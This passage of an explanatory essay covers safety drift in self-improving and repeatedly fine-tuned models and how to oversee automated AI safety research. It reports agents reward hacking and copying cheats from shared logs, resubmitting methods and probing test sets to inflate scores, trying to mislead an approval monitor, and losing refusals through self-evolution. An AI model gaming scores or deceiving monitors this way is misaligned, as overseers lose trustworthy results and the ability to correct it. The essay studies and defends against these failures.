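| Policy | Gradual decline | Rise and fall | Growing data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | – | 76.2% (15.00) | 92.2% (3.84) | 79.0% (0) |
| Baseline | 78.1% (0.06) | 76.6% (6.30) | 84.5% (0.10) | 77.9% (0) |
| Reset | 76.1% (1.18) | 79.1% (0.02) | 84.0% (0.08) | 77.1% (0) |
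| BAC | 78.4% (0) | 78.7% (0) | 82.5% (0.02) | 75.3% (0) |
| BABR | 78.4% (0) | 78.7% (0) | 82.5% (0.04) | 75.7% (0) |
| Fixed | 78.8% (0) | 69.7% (0) | 57.4% (0) | 68.2% (0) |

The ratio that BABR limits to 0.2 reached 0.54 for Reset in the gradual decline and 6.30 for Baseline in the rise and fall, but never exceeded 0.025 for BAC or BABR. A zero means no bad approvals occurred in 50 runs, so the true rate could still be a few per cent.

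The study's text contradicts its table in two places. It describes Baseline as the worst policy in the rise and fall, though Blind and Fixed had lower average performance and Blind made more errors. It also gives the final gap between Reset and BABR in the last simulation as 4%, though both ended at 80.2%.

Where most proposals were good, BAC and BABR had average sensitivity 0.4 to 1.8 points lower than Reset. Part of that difference comes from their stricter significance levels, so it overstates how much sensitivity is lost by comparing with every approved version. In the gradual decline, they finished more than 6 points ahead of Reset. A team with reliable proposals might reasonably choose Reset, but few can be sure in advance that their proposals will stay reliable.

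These four simulations assume that the patient population stays the same. In a fifth, performance rose and fell in a regular cycle, and every proposal was worse on average than the approved model. BAC still worked when all models rose and fell together. When the cycles were out of step, bad proposals looked better at some moments, and BAC approved some of them. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for Fixed. The journal version, *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021), suggests tracking the scores of all earlier proposals to check that their order is stable.

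In a training loop, keeping the population stable means keeping the test the same. If the test changes, the team needs a bridge run to link the old scores to the new ones. If every version has a numerical score on the same test, the team can check for losses by rescoring the approved versions and comparing a candidate with the highest score any of them gets on each measure.

Regulators have since had to choose a comparison point. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) quotes the FDA's rule for devices cleared on the basis of their similarity to one already on the market. A manufacturer that changes its device under an agreed plan must compare the device in a new submission with the version cleared before those changes. The changed device can become a comparison point only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. The current edition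 of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

China's regulator also uses the last registered version as the baseline, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. An update that only adds training data needs a new review if its performance differs from that version's by a statistically significant amount. Comparing against a fixed version keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed, but only if the test is large enough. If each version is tested on 200 cases and accuracy is 80%, a real loss of 4 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant.

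### Properties that the loop doesn't score

A promotion rule can limit losses only in the properties it measures. If a loop selects for coding ability and nobody tests honesty or the refusal of harmful requests, a candidate can lose any amount of either and still be promoted.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can get worse in every round while its measured score rises. Their example uses a benchmark with a time limit. Suppose the first program solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After ten rounds, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10.

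The decline in this example occurs without cheating or noise, and the promotion rule works perfectly on the score it uses. Moser and colleagues constructed the example to show that such a decline is possible, so it is not evidence of how often one happens. They propose keeping the low-budget test for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the lost tasks here.

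Losses of this kind have occurred in fine-tuning experiments. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and tried all six task orders. After each round, they measured how often the model complied with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

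On average, harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. It ended above the original level in every training order, but the size of the rise depended heavily on the order. When Llama was trained on science questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4%, while the two orders that ended with science questions ended at 47.7% on average. Three rounds of training on code alone, with a third of the data, also raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

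One Mistral sequence shows why the comparison point matters.

| Round | Harmful compliance | Change from previous round | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | – | – |
| 1. Science questions | 65.4% | +13.3 | +13.3 |
| 2. Summaries | 72.9% | +7.5 | +20.8 |
| 3. Code | 57.9% | −15.0 | +5.8 |

Someone who compared round three only with round two would report a large improvement in safety, although the model was still less safe than the original.

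On one benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same training cut Llama's refusal rate from 72.4% to 12.3%. This drop would look like progress in a loop that tracked only helpfulness, so a team has to measure both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested two ways to prevent the loss, both of which mixed 500 safety examples into each round. One trained the model on written answers that refused harmful requests and helped with harmless ones. The other trained the model to match the frozen original's outputs on the same examples, without using written answers as targets. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

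| Model and method | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no protection | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama, written answers | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, matching the original | 4.9% | 74.9% |

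Matching the frozen original largely stopped the drift, but it also preserved the original's faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. All the methods produced similar scores on the three training tasks, so those scores would not have shown which model was safe or which refused too much.

A model's internal similarity to the original was a poor guide to its safety. Earlier research had linked a pattern of activity inside models to refusal. In Mistral, this pattern stayed almost unchanged when the model matched the original (similarity 0.976) and changed considerably with written answers (0.718), yet the model with written answers complied with far fewer harmful requests.

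The models are small and most runs used a single seed, but the rises are too large to be chance. Smaller changes would be harder to detect. At Llama's original rate of about 6%, the difference between two models on 240 requests has a standard error of about 2 points, so a margin of half a point per round would be meaningless on this test.

### Safety in agents that improve themselves

A self-improving system generates its own training data or instructions, so nobody reviews each addition. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on coding or planning tasks they generated themselves. All of them did worse on safety benchmarks afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps with two 7-billion-parameter models, testing them every ten steps, safety declined gradually throughout.

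Another test used an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights never changed. The agent spent three rounds on real software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports similar results. It followed agents for up to 800 steps and found that safety declined even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusal reduced unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too much, as written answers did in fine-tuning.

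An agent can also behave unsafely by chance, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-improving personal assistant with a copy that could not change itself. The assistants handled a fictional user's emails, finances and health records. The self-improving ones could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary tasks. They then took safety tests with further changes switched off.

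Across all the safety tests tried during the benchmark's search, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). This 8-point difference is probably larger than it would be in everyday use, because the search kept revising its tests to find ones that only the self-improving agent would fail. On the 720 tests selected for the benchmark, the self-improving agents failed 316 and the unchanged copies failed none, but this comparison is less fair because those tests were selected on the basis that the unchanged copies passed them.

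Changes to tools caused failures most often in the selected tests (56%), followed by changes to instructions (39%) and memory (37%). One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. A monitor that read the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs involving tools, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

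Some properties may improve more slowly than others. *SAHOO* (2026) tests a self-improvement loop that monitors drift during the process. Code and mathematics scores rose by 16% to 18%, but truthfulness rose by only 3.8%. The paper didn't measure the loop without monitoring, so the results don't show how much the monitoring helped.

Researchers don't yet know how often ordinary self-improvement makes agents less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that most of the evidence starts after an update has entered the system, so it doesn't show how the loop selected that update. The survey recommends running a loop on harmless candidates, testing safety with a fixed set of probes, and recording both the updates the loop keeps and those it rejects. A team running such a loop should treat the probes as a held-out test, set a separate margin for each property, and compare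 each new version with both the frozen reference and the safest version so far.

### What a weight reset leaves behind

Resetting the weights leaves the data that earlier models wrote, and some traits pass through that data without appearing in it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment:

1. A prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
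2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. A student model trains on the numbers, which never mention cats.
4. The student sometimes turns out to love cats too.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. It depended on the teacher and student sharing the same or a closely related base model. A loop that resets its weights meets this condition in every round, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it come from the same original. Reading the data or filtering it for bad content wouldn't help, because nothing in it refers to the trait.

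The risk may depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The explanation covers only open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Shared logs can spread bad habits more directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program always failed. Agents had instructions to report such faults and not to write code that targeted particular tests. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

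Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came mainly from one sentence telling teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A "rejected" label removes the signal of approval, but the record still shows agents a working method.

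The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, but keeping the full record of code would probably have preserved it.

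Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended strongly on the task.

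These rates come from problems that nobody could pass honestly, so they are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating could spread even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. In the systems it studied, cheating also survived steps that combined several agents' candidates into one answer.

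Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving any warnings before that. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A team that resets a loop after finding a cheat should also remove the cheat from the logs. Nobody has tested how well removal works, but leaving the cheat in the logs with a "rejected" label isn't enough.

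### Models trained on their own output

Generated data can also lose information gradually, even if it contains no examples of bad behavior. In the simplest case, the model is a normal distribution, and each generation draws 100 numbers from the last model and fits a new one to them by maximum likelihood. On average, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation, which is within almost any allowed margin, but after 100 generations only 37% is left. Unusual values disappear first, while the average can look fine.

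Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known as model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text, and later generations produced sequences that the original model would almost never have written. Keeping 10% of the original data in each generation's training set made the decline much smaller.

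Their main experiments replaced the old data in every generation, which few real projects do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. In a simple regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after twenty it is 20 times the first generation's error. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

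1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many generations follow. The reason is that generation *i* contributes only a share 1/*i* of the data, and its effect on the squared error shrinks with the square of that share. Experiments with language, image and molecule models showed the same pattern, with errors growing when new data replaced the old but not when it accumulated.

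Neither study selected the generated data for quality. A loop that runs each program or checks each answer adds information from outside the model, so it should lose less than the loops in these experiments did. A filter for correct answers can still reduce variety, though. Accumulating data also protects a loop less if each round trains on a sample of fixed size. After twenty rounds that each add as much generated data as the original set, the original makes up less than 5% of the collection, and its share of each sample keeps falling unless the team reserves part of the sample for it.

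## Overseeing automated AI research

Teams of AI agents can propose changes to a model faster than people can read them. In one Anthropic study, agents proposed 1,601 training methods, and a reviewer who spent an hour on each would need 40 working weeks. Reviewers therefore have to rely on a few checks, most of which compare a result with a frozen reference.

### Agents that retrain the same model

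*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
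| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
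| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of the goal instead of the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Each failure had its own search:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each reads the guide, the leaderboard and the other agents' findings, then chooses a method.
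3. The agent describes the method in a short paper without results, and the software locks the text before training.
4. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or training data written by a stronger model.
5. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate program scores the result on three to five safety benchmarks and three capability tests, then posts the scores for all the agents.

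According to the appendices, each method is a complete program that trains the original target model and returns the new weights, and its score is measured against that model before training. Every method therefore starts from the same weights and is compared with the same baseline. The recipe and notes carry over between rounds, because agents can read and extend one another's code. When the team switched off this sharing in a search on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with sharing. This comparison used only one run per condition, and repeats of the same condition differed by more than six points, so the benefit of sharing is uncertain.

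The team chose target models with plenty of room to improve, which makes sense in a search for fixes. But the results come from models that behaved unusually badly at the start, and a better model would have less to gain.

### Results outside the search

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The winner's curse inflates these figures, so tests outside the search give better evidence. For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark.

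For each failure, Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for further testing. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one Claude model invents difficult scenarios for the target and another grades the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On this test, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, so it was the cleanest test in the main study.

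For two failures, the team also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard.

| Petri score, lower is safer | Untrained model | Bottom 1% | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may have stopped providing useful information, or the small models may have been near their limit. Eight methods are too few to settle this, but a reviewer could reasonably ask whether a simpler method from the middle of the leaderboard would do as well as the winner.

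The range of benchmarks mattered more. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the trained model did worse than the original.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't run experiments or revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows how much can be achieved when testing is easy to repeat, but is weaker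 evidence about who has better ideas.

### A capability check that can miss a 12-point loss

Anthropic's summary says the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper says the fixes "largely" preserved them, and its appendix explains the more cautious wording.

Every method had to pass tests of general knowledge (MMLU, 300 questions), mathematics (GSM8K, 200 questions) and instruction following (IFEval, 200 prompts). A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one test lay entirely below the original model's. At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, each interval extends about 6.4 points in either direction, so the intervals overlap until the loss reaches nearly 13 points. Testing the difference directly would detect a loss of about 9 points, and comparing the answers question by question could detect a smaller one.

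IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods. On five failures, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. GSM8K fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. No single loss was large enough to fail the check, but ten falls out of ten would be very unlikely if training had no effect on following instructions. The searches aren't fully independent because they shared five target models and one set of prompts, but the pattern is still hard to explain by chance.

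The same thing happened with a stricter check in two week-long searches, where agents tried to correct ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. A method failed the check if the trained model refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. On a scale from 1 to 10 for excessive refusal, the larger model started at 1.002, with a confidence interval reaching 1.005. The winning method scored 1.015, with an interval starting at 1.004, so it passed because the two intervals overlapped by 0.001. The smaller model's winning method passed with no margin.

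A search that maximises one score while limiting losses on another tends to end at the limit, so reviewers should set an agent's limit at a loss they would accept in the final model. The refusal check was still useful on the smaller model, where it rejected a method that scored 48.0 for safety, compared with 21.6 for the winner, because the model had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

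Every method in the main study starts from the original model, so the losses can't build up. They could build up if a team applied the ten fixes to one model, one after another, and compared each result only with the previous version.

### What a frozen reference lets a reviewer verify

A reviewer can check the winning method without checking the rest of the search. They take the original model, run the submitted program with new random seeds, and score the results. Sixteen 30-minute repeats take eight GPU-hours. If each method had continued from the last winner's weights, the reviewer would have to repeat the whole chain to reproduce the final model.

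Chen and colleagues could also exclude methods that cheated without worrying that later models had inherited weights from them. However, an agent could have read about a cheating method's high score and built on the same idea before anyone excluded the method.

The capability tests covered only knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm other abilities. They also didn't test whether the safety gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who plans more training after a fix would have to repeat the safety tests after that training.

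### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the trial closest to real model development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic usually provides. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 data sets on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's Petri score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%, which allows Sonnet 5's improvement to be compared with what the normal process achieved.

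The seven-point difference probably understates the released model's lead. The 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of Petri score. The released model presumably wasn't selected as the best of 50 on this audit. Its training also had to cover many things besides the ten failures, so Anthropic is comparing procedures with different aims when it describes the small data set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The trial does show that a weaker model can find useful alignment data for a stronger one when it has a good automated test.

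### The weak-to-strong project

An earlier project, from April 2026, shows how a very high score on a small model can fail to carry over to a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat answers people preferred.

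The score is the fraction of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels that a method closes. Both reference accuracies are frozen, so the score shows a method's progress and how much of the gap remains.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they also used the test set to guide their search, and Wen and colleagues say it was essentially a validation set.

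The agents also raised the score in ways nobody had predicted. An agent could find the correct label for a test question by changing one answer, submitting again and seeing whether the score rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds and used the highest-scoring one to train the next generation, which carried a lucky result forward into later models. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

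The August study blocked some of these routes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't change one answer at a time. Each method also had to start from the original weights.

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new data sets. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on code. They also tried a method on a chat preference task with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

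The production trial used a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models, so it doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have performed. The tested method estimated which of the weak model's labels were wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, which gave too little information in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, since they asked only for a one-word choice between two answers. The method's practical value remains unproven, and a frozen reference in a small experiment can't replace a test on the model a company intends to release.

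### Catching agents that cheat

In the August study, a monitor read the agents' reasoning and actions after each run, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed everything it flagged. This review confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied the format of a benchmark in the training data, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

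None of the 39 became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. The software could remove most of the incentive by detecting identical code and reporting the average of all its scores.

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The researchers, the approval monitor and the final reviewer also ran on the same model, so they may share blind spots. Planting known cheats among the attempts would show how many the monitor misses.

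Agents can also exploit random variation in scores when a language model grades open-ended writing. Once they notice this variation, they may find it easier to raise the score by resubmitting the same text than by improving it. A single run can produce a couple of hundred code changes, with descriptions that become harder to understand as the agents develop their own shorthand. A reviewer can copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve. The copy might lie, so the reviewer should compare its answer with the code the agent has been submitting.

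Checking a run after it ends is enough when the only danger is a false result, but it is too late if an agent can reach outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring during training and evaluation. If staff can't rule out a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

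### Errors that many results share

The agents' methods became more complicated during every search. The winning method against deception used six kinds of training example. Some came in pairs that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct only false statements. The descriptions written before training make such methods easier to follow, and a second monitor checks that the descriptions match the code.

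More complex methods generally scored higher, but mainly because both complexity and scores rose over time. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link was weaker or reversed. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for tests that remove each part of a winning method in turn.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, see a deeper problem. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their argument assumes that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research:

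1. Before releasing a more capable model, a developer has to judge whether it is safe. Nobody can test this directly by letting the model act where it could do serious harm, so the developer relies on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what those substitutes reveal about the new model takes judgment, and people's judgment on such questions is unreliable.
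3. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.
4. Agents with the same weights and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. A developer could therefore be far too confident that the model is safe, even if every study is careful and honest.

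Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains errors too. In most fields, later work corrects them, but a developer might not discover an error about a dangerous model until after releasing it. They rely mostly on argument to support their claim that AI errors will be harder to spot, and do not directly compare errors in human and automated research.

The August study shows that agents converge on the same ideas. In the sycophancy search, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the April project, giving each agent a different broad direction kept the search varied and raised the final score, so how people divide the work may matter.

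Chen and colleagues reply that their task avoids the main danger because it tests methods against benchmarks chosen in advance rather than relying on open-ended human judgment. They add that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check. The reply is convincing for the search itself. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks and Petri reflect how a model will behave in use, which is the kind of judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude models also played both the auditor and the judge in Petri, so an error common to Claude models could affect both the research and its evaluation.

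Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing review methods on problems with known answers. One team could ask an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and another could try to find the errors with AI help. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check closely.

### Company and government rules with a baseline

Rules for AI developers can also use either a fixed or a moving baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed one, 2024, for its two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent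 progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI says it will halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A fixed baseline can reveal gradual acceleration that a moving one would hide. If research became 1.5 times as fast every year, comparing each year with the previous one would always give 1.5, while comparing 2028 with 2024 would give just over 5.

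The disadvantage of a 2024 baseline is that nobody can rerun it. Biologists can thaw an ancestral strain, but OpenAI can't bring back its researchers as they were before they used current tools. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that the framework doesn't define a generation of improvement or say how many months count as "several". It proposes halting instead when an independent body finds that models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person two months. That would be easier to test, although success on long tasks is only an indirect measure of how fast research is moving.

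The thresholds may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further to reflect more capable models. It was still using the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024 and since revised, used both a fixed baseline and one that can move. The fixed baseline was the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, and the test was whether AI could fit two years of progress at that rate into one. Anthropic estimated the rate at about 35-fold growth a year in effective computing power, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. The other test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. That baseline can move without anyone changing the text, because the job changes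 as AI takes over its easier parts.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets developers do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". A newer model can become a reference after a full risk assessment, so this baseline can move forward. This creates a danger of bio-creep, which the full assessment limits if it covers total risk and not only the change since the last model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety measures under the code and overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, so one company can work with both a fixed baseline and a moving one.

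### A reviewer's checklist

- **Inheritance:** Find out which weights, code, data and notes each candidate received from earlier rounds. Check the answer by retraining the winner from the stated starting weights.
- **Reference:** Ask who chose it, how well it was tuned, and whether they chose it because it scored badly. Score it again alongside the winner.
- **Repeats:** Retrain the winner with new seeds on the same type of machine, and count every earlier run of the same method.
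- **Test data:** List which scores the agents saw, which scores people used to choose the final method, and which tests played no part in either choice.
- **Losses:** Work out the largest loss that each capability check could miss. Look for small losses in the same direction across several methods.
- **Complexity:** Remove parts of the winning method one at a time, and try a simpler method from lower on the leaderboard.
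- **Cheating:** Plant known cheats to test the monitor. Read some attempts that it didn't flag.
- **Independence:** Check whether the same model proposed, approved and graded the work. Have people or a different model grade a sample.
- **Shared assumptions:** Name the assumption that most of the evidence relies on, and ask what would remain if it were false.
- **Transfer:** Test the method on the model that the developer intends to release, and test again after any further training.
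- **Rules:** For each safety threshold, ask whether the baseline is fixed, who can change it, and whether anyone can still measure it.
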